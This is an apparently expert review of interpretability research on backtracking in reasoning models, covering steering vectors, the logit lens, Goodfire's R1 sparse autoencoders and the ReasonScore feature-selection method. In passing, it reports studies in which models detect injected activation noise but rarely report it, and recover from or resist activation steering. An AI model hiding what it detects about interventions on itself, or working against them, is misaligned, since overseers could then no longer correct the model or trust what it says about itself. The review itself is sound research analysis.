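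They don't cover every way the metric can go wrong. The metric counts words, while the appendix compares sentences, and a single sentence can contain any number of "waits". In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) steered the same distilled Llama with features chosen because they raise the probability of "wait". Many of those features quickly produced loops of "WaitWait...", which would score very high on the metric. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* reports no accuracy figures and no coherence measure that would exclude such loops, so tests 4 and 5 remain unresolved.

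The word "wait" also does not always accompany the same behaviour. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" in a trace by whether it comes before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Those before the jump typically reconsider or extend the reasoning, while those after it tend to introduce a check of a solution the model has already reached. A vector that only increased self-verification would therefore also raise the count of "wait".

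### The logit lens

A steering vector $v$ might produce "Wait" trivially, by pointing in the direction that the model converts into that word. The logit lens tests for this. A transformer's final unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to a vector from an earlier layer, so the entries of $W_U v$ show how much $v$ would raise each token's score if the later layers left it unchanged.

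The researchers averaged those entries over the cue words:

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} (W_U v)_j .$$

For this test, $B$ contains the tokens for "wait" and "but", whereas the metric uses "wait" and "hmm". They computed $s$ for vectors from every layer of both models, using each model's unembedding matrix.

The base-derived vector from layer 10 is effective for steering but has no significant positive score, while vectors from later layers have positive scores but are less effective. This is consistent with how a transformer works. Near the end of the stack, the residual stream mostly has to encode the next token, so a difference of means there will reflect which words the model is about to write. At layer 10, more than twenty layers remain, and the stream can carry information that has not yet been turned into a word. Similarly, in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky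 and colleagues (2025) trained vectors by reinforcement learning, inserted them into a base model, and found that the last-layer vector mainly raised the probability of particular opening tokens, such as "To" and "Step".

The layer-10 vector passes the logit lens test. But like the earlier comparison with token embeddings, this test rules out only the most direct way the vector could promote "Wait". Measuring the probability of "Wait" in the steered model's final output would also capture indirect effects through later layers.

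Averaging over $B$ could also hide a boost to the real cue words. According to a footnote, $B$ covers every token that contains "wait" or "but", regardless of case, which taken literally includes "button", "attribute" and "distribution". If 10 of 200 matching tokens were real cue words and the vector raised only those, by 2 each, the average would be only 0.1. The positive scores at later layers show that the measure can still detect a boost, but it could miss a moderate one at layer 10. Listing the tokens that the vector promotes most would be a simple way to check.

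### Noise and the other baselines

The earlier experiment had no control for test 2. Ward and colleagues compared their vector with five other ways of altering the distilled model's activations:

- adding the overall mean activation
- adding random Gaussian noise
- adding a multiple of each activation to itself, which makes it longer without turning it
- adding a vector for deduction
- adding a vector for initialising, where the model restates the problem.

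The first three controls test only whether any large disturbance would have the same effect, so the last two are stricter. The backtracking vector raised the frequency of "Wait" well above the level for any of the five. The comparison with the deduction vector is particularly useful because the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.56 for this model in the previous experiment. What they share apparently isn't enough to make the model backtrack.

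This is good evidence on test 2, but the comparison doesn't include an uncertainty vector. In the same model, the uncertainty vector has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the backtracking vector, which is higher than the deduction vector's. A vector that makes the model express uncertainty might well produce "wait" as often as a backtracking vector does.

Gaussian noise unexpectedly raised the share of "Wait", by an amount the paper calls nontrivial and the LessWrong summary calls slight. The noisy outputs the researchers looked at were still coherent and contained more backtracking. Random noise has almost no component along any particular direction, so it probably didn't work by activating the backtracking direction by chance. Perhaps the noise caused small errors, which the model then corrected. Or the model may have detected the disturbance itself and treated it as a sign that something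 was wrong. The second explanation is plausible because *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that one model, Olmo3.1-32B, locates such disturbances with high accuracy, although it rarely reports them when asked.

In either case, the effect of a steering vector on a model like this should be compared with the effect of a noise vector of the same norm, not with an unsteered trace. If almost any disturbance makes the model output "Wait" more often, part of every steering vector's effect may come from the disturbance alone.

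### A direction that steers but does not detect

If the direction represented backtracking, the model's activations should lie further along it before a backtracking sentence than elsewhere. The researchers checked this by projecting the mean-subtracted activations at layer 10 onto the base-derived vector. In the traces they examined, the projection was positive across much of the text. In some places the direction was active but no backtracking followed, and in others the model backtracked while the direction was inactive. These were case studies, with no overall figure for how well the direction predicts backtracking.

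A vector computed from the moments before backtracking can still fail to pick them out, because a difference of means guarantees only that the averages differ. Suppose projections average 1.3 before backtracking and 1.0 elsewhere, both with a standard deviation of 1. If they follow normal distributions, a random position before backtracking will have a higher projection than a random ordinary position only 58% of the time. Backtracking is also rare, at under 2% of sentences in these traces, so even a fairly good detector would produce many false positives.

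The researchers suggest that the direction is one of several signals that the model combines. A toy version shows how such a signal could steer without detecting. Suppose the model backtracks when the sum of three signals passes 10, and each normally lies between 0 and 4:

| Situation | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Sum | Backtracks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | no |
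| Before a natural backtrack | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | yes |
| Ordinary text, small steering | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 | no |
| Ordinary text, moderate steering | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 | yes |

Signal 1 is equally strong in the first two rows, so it doesn't distinguish them. Yet adding enough of it causes backtracking, by raising it to a level it never reaches naturally. The third row also matches the researchers' observation that the vector works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. In this example, removing signal 1 would prevent the natural backtrack as well. The real direction can't be necessary for every backtrack, though, since some occur while it is inactive.

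In another model, at least, a direction can be used for both detection and steering. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) builds one in Qwen3-8B from 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The researchers take the next paragraph the assistant writes after discovering the criterion. They average the activations before and after the point where that paragraph meets the criterion, then subtract the first average from the second. The resulting direction should represent something like being on the right track.

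On problems from the AIME competition, activations dropped along this direction just before the model backtracked. Steering towards the low end increased the share of traces that backtracked, and steering towards the high end reduced it. Jiang and colleagues also identify backtracking by phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually", so their result has the same weakness as word counts. But they built the direction from rewritten paragraphs without labelling any backtracking, so it can't have picked up the typical wording of backtracking sentences.

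### What the base model already had

The evidence for repurposing is that a direction in the base model's activations induces backtracking only in the distilled model. What the direction represents is unknown. Ward and colleagues investigated whether it might be something like uncertainty, but the result was inconclusive. It may only represent a feature of the preceding text. Both models read the same text, so if the sentences before a backtrack tend to state a hasty conclusion or a tentative number, both models will represent that, and the difference of means will include it. The distilled model may simply have learnt to reconsider at such points.

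That would still count as repurposing, but it is a weaker claim than that the base model could already backtrack in some hidden way. The abstract for the work's ICML workshop presentation is titled *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*. The paper's title replaces "Mechanisms" with "Representations", and its abstract adds that the direction doesn't induce backtracking in the base model. The newer wording fits the evidence better, because the base model has the representation but apparently not the mechanism that turns it into backtracking.

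*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also concludes that fine-tuning on reasoning data repurposes features the base model shares. But in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models reason by adding trained vectors at points chosen using the reasoning model's activations. With the same pair of Llamas, the steered base model solved 33.1% of MATH-500, compared with 32.3% without steering and 94.0% for the distilled model. They infer that distillation installs new mechanisms. Both findings can hold if the base model supplies some of the inputs to backtracking and distillation supplies the response.

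Ward and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and acknowledge that it rests on a single reasoning model. That model is distilled, so testing whether the result carries over to models trained by reinforcement learning would require repeating the experiment on one. Within the Llama pair, the most informative next step would be to remove the direction from the distilled model's activations while it reasons. If backtracking fell substantially, and changes of approach without a cue word also fell, the distilled model would be relying on something it inherited from the base model.

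## The sparse autoencoders released for the full R1 model

The experiments so far mostly used models distilled from R1. In 2025 Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, released two SAEs for R1 itself. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, a post by Dron Hazra and colleagues at Goodfire, reports that these SAEs contain features for backtracking. But its two steering examples use features for division and for answering quickly, so the release provides no evidence about steering backtracking. The post is relevant here mainly because it reports that steering R1 from the first token fails and that steering too strongly can return the model to its normal behaviour.

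### Two dictionaries for one layer

Goodfire trained one SAE on R1's activations over a custom general reasoning dataset, which it also released. It trained the other on OpenR1-Math, a dataset from Hugging Face's *Open R1* project to reconstruct the training data and code that DeepSeek did not publish.

The name of Goodfire's repository, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, indicates that the activations come from layer 37. A settings file for the mathematics SAE gives an input width of 7,168 and an expansion factor of 4, so the dictionary has 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 features. The file also sets $k$ = 128, which indicates a k-sparse autoencoder. This type keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. For example, with $k$ = 2, strengths of (0.3, 4, 1, 2.5) become (0, 4, 0, 2.5). Setting $k$ fixes the number of active features without the sparsity penalty described in the first section.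 In this SAE, 128 features, or 0.45% of the dictionary, can be active on any token.

The dictionary is small for such a large model. It has four features for each dimension of the residual stream, while the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained for the distilled Llama has 16. R1 probably represents more concepts than an 8-billion-parameter model does, so a single feature is more likely to combine several concepts. A feature that seems to represent backtracking might also represent doubt or checking.

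The model card doesn't give these settings for the general reasoning SAE, nor does it give the number of tokens Goodfire used for either SAE or how accurately either one reconstructs R1's activations. Without a reconstruction figure, readers can't tell how much of what R1 computes at layer 37 is missing from the features.

The missing token count matters because Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* later put the number of tokens needed for very large models in the billions. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model with a trillion parameters, the company collected activations on 3 billion tokens. Goodfire's list of public datasets includes r1-collect, which has 27,300 rows and is probably the custom reasoning dataset for R1. If each row held one trace of 10,000 tokens, the dataset would total 273 million tokens, less than a tenth of the number used for Kimi K2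 Thinking.

Goodfire also warns on the card that its first upload of the "logic" SAE, presumably the general reasoning one, was incorrect. It uploaded the right version on 17 April 2025. Anyone with an earlier download should replace it before looking up a feature by number.

### Reading a backtracking feature without running R1

The evidence for a backtracking feature in this release is its top-activating examples, the passages that activate it most strongly. Goodfire presents five selected features from the general reasoning SAE, numbers 15204, 24186, 18911, 17462 and 12281. It also uploaded databases of the top-activating examples for every feature, because most independent researchers can't run R1. Readers can look up a feature there and judge from the passages whether its label fits.

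The SAE fits on an ordinary computer. The mathematics SAE's encoder and decoder contain about 411 million weights, which take up 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each, and Goodfire's sample code loads them on a CPU. R1's weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. With the SAE alone, a reader can compare the directions of two features, for example to see whether the dictionary has several near-copies of a backtracking feature. But calculating a feature's strength on a new trace requires R1's activations on that trace, and steering requires running R1.

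Top-activating examples are a limited test of a label. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens and its top 20 examples all show backtracking. The other 9,980 tokens could show something else, and the model could also backtrack many times while the feature is inactive. A feature that responds only to the word "Wait" might have nearly the same top examples as a feature for backtracking. To tell them apart, a reader could check whether the feature is active when the model changes course without a cue word, and when "wait" has an unrelated meaning, as in a word problem about waiting for a bus.

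### Steering only after the opening words

Goodfire usually starts steering at the first token of a model's response, but on R1 steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

One of the post's examples uses the prompt "What is 1024 times 2?" and feature 22286, which Goodfire labels "Division". The correct answer is 2,048, but if the feature makes R1 divide instead of multiply, the answer should be 512. An interactive panel covers strengths from 0 to 10 and marks those at which the steering succeeded. This outcome is easier to check than a change in backtracking because it doesn't require a judge or a word count. However, the example is a single prompt without a control. A good control would be to add a subtraction feature instead. If the answer became 1,022, that would suggest that each feature changes the operation in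 a specific way.

Goodfire also found attention sinks near the end of the opening. An attention sink is usually defined as a token that draws a large share of attention from later tokens, regardless of its meaning. Goodfire identifies sinks by activations far stronger than average and normally finds them at the beginning of a response. The active features also changed sharply at the end of the opening, and again between the reasoning trace and the final answer.

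More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in R1's training that the model treats them as part of the prompt, and that its response effectively begins after them.

A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that steering has little chance of changing the next word when that word is almost certain. Suppose steering lowers a word's log-odds by 4. A word with a probability of 99.9% drops only to 94.8%, but a word at 60% drops to 2.7%. The same vector could therefore leave a stock opening intact but change a less certain word later. This would not explain why starting early would make steering less effective later in the trace, if that is what happened. Goodfire doesn't describe how the early attempts failed or whether the steering continued past the opening.

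An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by comparing steering only during the opening, only after it, and throughout. They could also give R1 an unfamiliar opening of the same length and start steering straight after it. If steering worked equally well then, the effect would not depend on the familiar phrase.

Research on another model supports the idea that a stock opening can have a special role. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Think*, studied Qwen3-8B, which can answer with its reasoning switched on or off. They changed the opening of the response and counted "wait" in the outputs on MATH-500:

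| Opening | Accuracy | Occurrences of "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 83.2% | 2,082 |
| Reasoning off, followed by "Okay" | 92.3% | 33,724 |
| Reasoning on, starting with "Okay" | 94.6% | 81,367 |

In the settings with "Okay", that word received more attention from later tokens than any other part of the opening. In another model, whose training traces began with "We need", the attention went to "We" instead. So the opening's role seems to come from the training text, as Goodfire suggests for R1. But Yang and colleagues changed prompts and did no steering. Also, the first word drew the attention in their models, whereas R1's sinks come near the end of the phrase.

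In their counts, adding the single word "Okay" made "wait" 16 times as frequent, so a steering vector that changed the opening could change how often a model backtracks without representing backtracking. Experiments can rule this out by starting to steer after the opening.

It is unclear whether the models distilled from R1 have the same sinks. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found a sink on the beginning-of-text token in three of them. It measured attention from the final answer and treated the whole reasoning trace as one segment, so a second sink inside the trace would not have shown up.

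Steering from the start can work in at least some settings. In a preliminary test on AIME 2024, *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracted a feature for "multi-perspective verification" at every token the model generated. The average number of such checks per response fell from 13 to 9. Traces also shortened from about 14,000 tokens to 12,000, so the number of checks per thousand tokens fell by only about 19%. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem in thirty. Subtracting the feature appears to reduce self-verification, but showing that the effect is specific to this feature would require a comparison with an unrelated one.

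### Steering too hard

When an experimenter steers a feature more and more strongly, the model's text usually becomes dominated by the corresponding concept and then incoherent. Goodfire gives the example of a dog feature, which makes a model write more and more about dogs until the text breaks down. With some features in R1, Goodfire saw an extra stage before incoherence. The steered behaviour appeared at first, but as the strength rose further, R1 went back to responding as it would without steering. The text became incoherent only at still higher strengths.

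The published example applies feature 15072, which Goodfire labels "Answer Quickly", to the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" Steering with it is supposed to shorten R1's thinking, and the panel again marks the strengths at which this worked. Reasoning length seems easier to control in the distilled Qwen-7B. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) built a steering vector from one example's long and short reasoning, and used it to lengthen or shorten the model's reasoning on school mathematics problems without losing accuracy.

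Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly detects when steering has disturbed its activations too much, then stops and corrects course, which would make the reversal a form of backtracking. Reasoning models might do this more than other models because their training rewards detecting when an approach isn't working.

Such a reversal doesn't fit the simplest picture of steering, in which the probability of the target concept rises with steering strength and then levels off. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, for the case where the preceding text is fixed. But in a long trace, R1 conditions on what it has already written, which steering has changed. Steering could make the concept more likely at each token and still produce text strange enough for the model to reject a few sentences later.

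In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of recovery in Llama and Gemma models without R1-style reasoning training. They gave each model 38 requests for explanations and steered it with SAE features unrelated to the request. In one case, a feature for body positions made Llama-3.3-70B answer a probability question by discussing standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation while the steering was still on.

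Llama-3.3-70B made a fresh start in 7.4% of steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved their answers in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a fresh start. So recovery from steering is not unique to reasoning models, but in this experiment it was too rare to produce the consistent reversal that Goodfire describes. Recovery was most frequent at intermediate steering strengths, and stronger steering led to repetition.

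To help determine whether the model detects the disturbance in its activations or only notices the odd text, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model a response that had already gone off topic. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. The text alone was enough to trigger corrections, and steering seems to have made them less likely. However, under the same steering, the model stayed on topic better after its own correction than after an inserted on-topic passage of the same length, so something besides the preceding words may have helped.

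The researchers also found 26 features associated with self-correction. Setting their strengths to zero reduced the share of responses with a fresh start from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features had no such effect. A similar experiment would test Goodfire's hypothesis directly. Researchers could steer R1 hard enough to cause the reversal, check whether its backtracking features become active just before the model returns to normal, and then suppress those features. If the steered behaviour came back, the model would have been using them to recover.

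Researchers would first need to establish how reliable the reversal is. Goodfire doesn't report how many responses it sampled at each strength. Suppose steering succeeds 80% of the time at each of four neighbouring strengths, and an experimenter generates one response at each. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and a failure at a high strength could look like a reversal. Goodfire says it has not systematically studied how often either of the two effects it reports occurs, or what causes them.

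If the reversal is real, steering a backtracking feature at only one strength could miss its effect, so experiments should test a range. The strength used for controls matters too, because steering even an irrelevant feature can make a model write "wait, that's not right". McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength for each feature until the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Matching a backtracking feature and its controls this way would show whether the feature causes more backtracking than controls that lower the score equally.

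They also got better results by adding their Llama-3.3-70B features at layer 33 than at layer 50, where the features came from. Layer 37 may likewise not be the best place to steer R1.

### Other public dictionaries

Very little later work appears to build on the R1 release. No published experiment seems to have steered R1's backtracking with these SAEs or repeated either of Goodfire's observations on the full model. Goodfire later trained an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking and reports steering that model's chain of thought while the model generates it. Goodfire's public models on Hugging Face don't include that SAE, but they include one for gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI.

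Researchers with less hardware can use SAEs for the distilled models. Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* page hosts a set that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made for the distilled Llama-8B. The team released it in February 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page. Goodfire released its own SAEs two months later and described them as the first public ones for "a true reasoning model", which is correct only if distilled models don't count as true reasoning models.

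| Dictionary | Model | Training text | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenR1-Math | 28,672 |
| Neuronpedia, Llama Scope R1 | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | OpenR1-Math, with or without web text | about 32,000 |
| EleutherAI | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | educational web pages | about 65,000 |

Llama Scope R1 is the easiest of these to explore, because anyone can view its features in a web browser. Judging by the file names, the team trained one version on 800 million tokens of OpenR1-Math and another, shown on Neuronpedia's *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K* page, on 400 million tokens from OpenR1-Math and 400 million of web text. Comparing the two could show which features appear only when an SAE is trained mostly on reasoning traces. However, Neuronpedia draws its examples for the mathematics-only version from 128-token passages, which may include the sentence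 where the model reopens an answer but not the answer itself. This makes backtracking harder to recognise.

The choice of training text may affect how well an SAE captures reasoning. *Resa* (2025) used SAEs to help fine-tune a distilled R1 model. The fine-tuned model's average accuracy across six benchmarks was 47.4% with an SAE trained from scratch on reasoning data and 45.0% with a general-purpose SAE used without further training. The gap is small, and the model's accuracy does not measure the quality of individual features.

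For newer models, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models with SAEs trained on pretraining data. The Hugging Face user dams2005 has released *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, a set for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 that would allow a test on an open reasoning model outside the R1 family.

*Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*, an exploratory blog post from outside EleutherAI, applies the EleutherAI dictionary to the distilled Qwen-1.5B on 32 school mathematics problems, with at most 400 tokens per response. Feature 32456 in layer 10 was among the strongest in 28 of the 32 responses, and the author links it to words typical of reasoning. The experiment did not include steering. The post may also have applied the dictionary to the wrong activations. EleutherAI's sample code loads a dictionary for the output of one component of layer 10, but the post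 describes encoding the layer's full hidden state. If the author used that dictionary on the hidden state, the feature strengths would be weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

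## Features chosen by a list of reasoning words

Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the distilled Llama-8B, chose features that are most active near ten words such as "wait" and "perhaps", and steered with them on three benchmarks. Accuracy rose with most of the features they report, and so did the length of the traces. But the largest gains in accuracy and the largest gains in length came from different features, and they did not steer with random features for comparison. A later experiment, which chose features by the words they make more likely, has better controls, but it steers at the model's last layer, where a direction can do little except change which words come next.

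The SAE reads the output of layer 19, about 60% of the way through the model. The researchers trained it on a billion tokens, half from people's conversations with chatbots and half from OpenThoughts-114k, a dataset of traces written by R1. The 2025 version of the paper reports that the SAE explains 68.5% of the variance in the activations with 86 active features per token, while the version for the 2026 AAAI conference reports 84.2% with 85.

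### Ten words

To build the word list, Galichin and colleagues compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same mathematics problems. For each word, they subtracted its frequency in the solutions from its frequency in the traces. They kept the words with the largest differences, removed those common in books, and picked ten from the rest by hand, partly based on research into how people talk when they reason together. The ten are "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They kept "but" even though it is common in books, because earlier researchers treated it as a strong sign of reasoning.

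The list also includes words that don't signal doubt or backtracking, such as "therefore", which usually introduces a deduction. So it picks out R1's style of reasoning in general rather than backtracking or self-verification in particular.

In an appendix, Galichin and colleagues tested whether the reasoning words matter by preventing the model from writing them. As a control, they banned ten random words and averaged the results over ten such sets. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. The figures in brackets are average tokens per trace.

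| Banned words | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12,400) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| Ten reasoning words | 20.0% (9,100) | 86.6% (2,500) | 41.9% (5,700) |
| Ten random words | 48.6% (13,300) | 89.4% (4,200) | 48.5% (8,900) |

The paper describes these figures as the accuracy of single responses, but the top row is identical to the unsteered row of the steering results, where accuracy comes from a majority vote over four responses. If the top row also reports votes, comparing the bans with it exaggerates the damage they do. Comparing the two bans avoids this problem. By that comparison, the reasoning words account for 28.6 points on AIME, 6.6 on GPQA Diamond and 2.8 on MATH-500.

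These reasoning words seem to help the model reason, at least on hard problems, so a feature that only made the model write them more often might also raise accuracy.

### How ReasonScore ranks features

Galichin and colleagues rank the features with a metric they call ReasonScore. They first mark a window around every listed word, from two tokens before it to three tokens after it, since a feature involved in a change of course should also be active as the model approaches the word and moves on from it. Let $\mu_i^{+}$ be the average strength of feature $i$ inside these windows and $\mu_i^{-}$ its average strength everywhere else. Then

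$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}} .$$

The first fraction is the feature's share of all activation near the listed words, and the last fraction is its share elsewhere. Using shares instead of raw strengths keeps a feature from scoring well just because it is strong everywhere.

The factor $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. If $p_i(r)$ is the feature's average strength near word $r$, divided by the sum of its averages for all ten, then

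$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\,\log p_i(r).$$

This is a normalised entropy. It equals 1 when the feature is equally active near all ten words and 0 when it is active near only one of them. The exponent $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.7, controls how much unevenness costs. For example, suppose a feature has 1% of the activation near the listed words and 0.1% elsewhere:

| Active near | $H_i$ | $H_i^{0.7}$ | ReasonScore |
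|---|---|---|---|
| all ten words equally | 1 | 1 | 0.90% |
| four words equally | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60% |
| two words equally | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.33% |
| one word | 0 | 0 | −0.10% |

A feature that responds only to "wait" gets a negative score, so the metric excludes the simplest word detectors. But it also gives lower scores to features specific to backtracking. A feature active only near "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively" scores a third lower than one active near all ten words. The windows could also favour punctuation features, because most of the ten words can open a sentence and be followed by a comma. A feature for that comma could score highly without representing any kind of reasoning.

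### From 65,536 features to ten

The researchers kept the top 0.3% of features, about 200. For each, they read passages where it was active and looked at which tokens it promotes. They judged 46 to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection, and report that none of these has a close match in an SAE trained on the base model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether other features selected from this SAE respond to reasoning or only to its wording.

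To be kept, a feature had to promote tokens related to reasoning, among other conditions. Steering with the 46 features should therefore produce more reasoning words almost by construction, so finding such words in the steered text would not independently confirm the labels.

Galichin and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe what changed when they steered each feature at strengths from −4 to 4, and then group the features by these descriptions. According to GPT-4o's descriptions, strengthening the features in the "self-correction and backtracking" group makes the model correct itself repeatedly, and weakening them makes it commit to its first answer. This is the closest the paper comes to test 1 for backtracking, but it relies on GPT-4o's impressions. The researchers didn't count backtracks in the steered traces, and a judge asked to explain a feature's effect will probably describe one even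 if there is none.

They then steered with each of the 46 features at strength 2 on MATH-500. Nine features raised accuracy by at least 0.5 points, 29 left it unchanged or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. They selected the top nine and feature 3942, which made responses much shorter with little loss of accuracy.

A gain of 0.5 points is only two or three problems out of 500, so chance could produce many of these gains. If no feature had any effect, and the difference between a steered and an unsteered run varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 31% of the features, or 14 of the 46, would still gain at least 0.5 points. Some of the nine that gained this much may really help, but a count of nine is not evidence that any do.

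### Different features for accuracy and length

The published table covers seven of the ten selected features. Accuracy is again a majority vote over four responses, with average tokens in brackets.

| Feature | GPT-4o's group | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | | 53.3% (12,400) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| 3942 | edge cases | 56.7% (11,100) | 93.0% (3,400) | 46.5% (6,700) |
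| 4395 | depth and thoroughness | 56.7% (14,700) | 95.4% (4,100) | 52.0% (8,500) |
| 16441 | elaboration | 60.0% (14,000) | 95.0% (4,100) | 54.0% (8,300) |
| 16778 | numerical validation; self-correction | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| 25953 | self-correction | 60.0% (12,800) | 94.2% (4,200) | 53.0% (8,100) |
| 46691 | edge cases | 56.7% (14,000) | 94.2% (4,200) | 54.0% (8,000) |
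| 61104 | elaboration | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |

The paper's abstract states that amplifying the features raises performance by 2.2% while making the traces 20.5% longer. Both figures come from MATH-500, but from different features. Feature 4395 gained the 2.2 points with traces only 5% longer, and feature 16778 wrote 20.5% more for a gain of 0.8 points. The other two benchmarks show the same mismatch:

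| Benchmark | Largest gain in accuracy | Change in length with that feature | Largest gain in length | Change in accuracy with that feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.4 points (61104) | −3% | 18.5% (4395) | +3.4 points |
| MATH-500 | 2.2 points (4395) | +5% | 20.5% (16778) | +0.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0 points (16441, 46691) | +5%, +1% | 13.9% (16778) | +1.0 point |

The paper also says that seven of the ten features consistently increase both accuracy and trace length. Only five of the seven in the table do so on all three benchmarks, since 61104 and 3942 shorten the traces. The claim can be right only if two of the three features with unpublished results also increase both. The text gives an average reduction of 7.7% for feature 3942, but in the table its traces are 10 to 15% shorter. The 7.7% figure matches feature 61104 on MATH-500, so it may be a mix-up.

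The largest gain, on AIME, is only four problems. Even if steering fixed four and broke none, chance would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight. The AIME gain is also the best of seven results. The gains on MATH-500 are hard to trust because the researchers chose nine of the features based on accuracy on that benchmark.

GPQA Diamond is the fairest of the three benchmarks because it wasn't used to select the features. Steering with each of the six features in the table that came from the top nine raised the score there by two to eight questions. That is mildly encouraging, but all six comparisons share one unsteered baseline, and if that run was unlucky, every feature will seem to help. The AIME results are weak evidence of this problem, since all seven features beat the baseline, including 3942, which the researchers selected for its shorter responses. Repeating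 the unsteered run a few times would show whether the baseline was unlucky, and would take little compute.

### Steered traces and missing controls

The labels don't predict the features' effects very well. GPT-4o put features 3942 and 46691 in the same group, yet 3942 shortens the traces on every benchmark and 46691 lengthens them. The researchers themselves label 46691 and 4395 as reflection features, and both increase accuracy and trace length, as test 5 requires. But feature 61104, the uncertainty feature, does not fit its label, for the reason given in the first section.

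Longer traces are weak evidence because amplifying or suppressing features can apparently lengthen them. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing the most active SAE features in the distilled Qwen-7B produced longer text, with more signs of the model monitoring its own reasoning but less information.

The full traces in the appendix, with and without steering, are better evidence on test 3. In one MATH-500 problem, the task is to find the number Remmy should multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. The unsteered model answers 15, the result of the division. The steered model also reaches 15, but then rereads the question and corrects its answer to 3/2, the multiplier. This fits the first section's definition of backtracking, because the model does more than add an extra "wait".

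In another trace, the steered model repeatedly counts the letter r in "strawberry", switching between two and three, while the unsteered model gets the right answer in a few sentences. Steering changes the reasoning in both cases but helps only in the first. Galichin and colleagues chose these examples, and the captions don't name the features, so the examples can't show how common either outcome is.

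The steered model also remains coherent enough to solve most of the problems, which is reasonable evidence for test 4 at this strength.

The experiment falls short on Test 2 because neither of the paper's two random controls involves steering. One is the ban on random words. The other is part of a comparison of layers, in which the researchers trained SAEs at five other layers and looked for features active on the same tokens as those from layer 19. In layer 15, for example, they found close matches for 39.5% of the top 200 features and 24% of 100 random ones. So features with a high ReasonScore tend to persist across layers, but the researchers steered only at layer 19.

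They also trained an SAE on Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B and found features with similar activation patterns, but didn't steer with those either. That model is also based on Llama 3.1, so the result is weak evidence that such features exist in other architectures.

The roughly 154 features that passed the ReasonScore cutoff but failed the manual check would make a good control. They are active near the same words, and the researchers could select from them on MATH-500 in the same way. If the best nine raised accuracy as much, the labels would not explain the gains.

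### Choosing features by the words they promote

A feature that is active near a word doesn't necessarily affect what the model writes. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues therefore chose features by their effect on the output. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the last layer of the distilled Llama-8B and of Qwen3-8B. They then looked for features that control five reasoning strategies, including backtracking and "multi-perspective verification", a form of self-verification in which the model checks a conclusion by another method or on specific cases.

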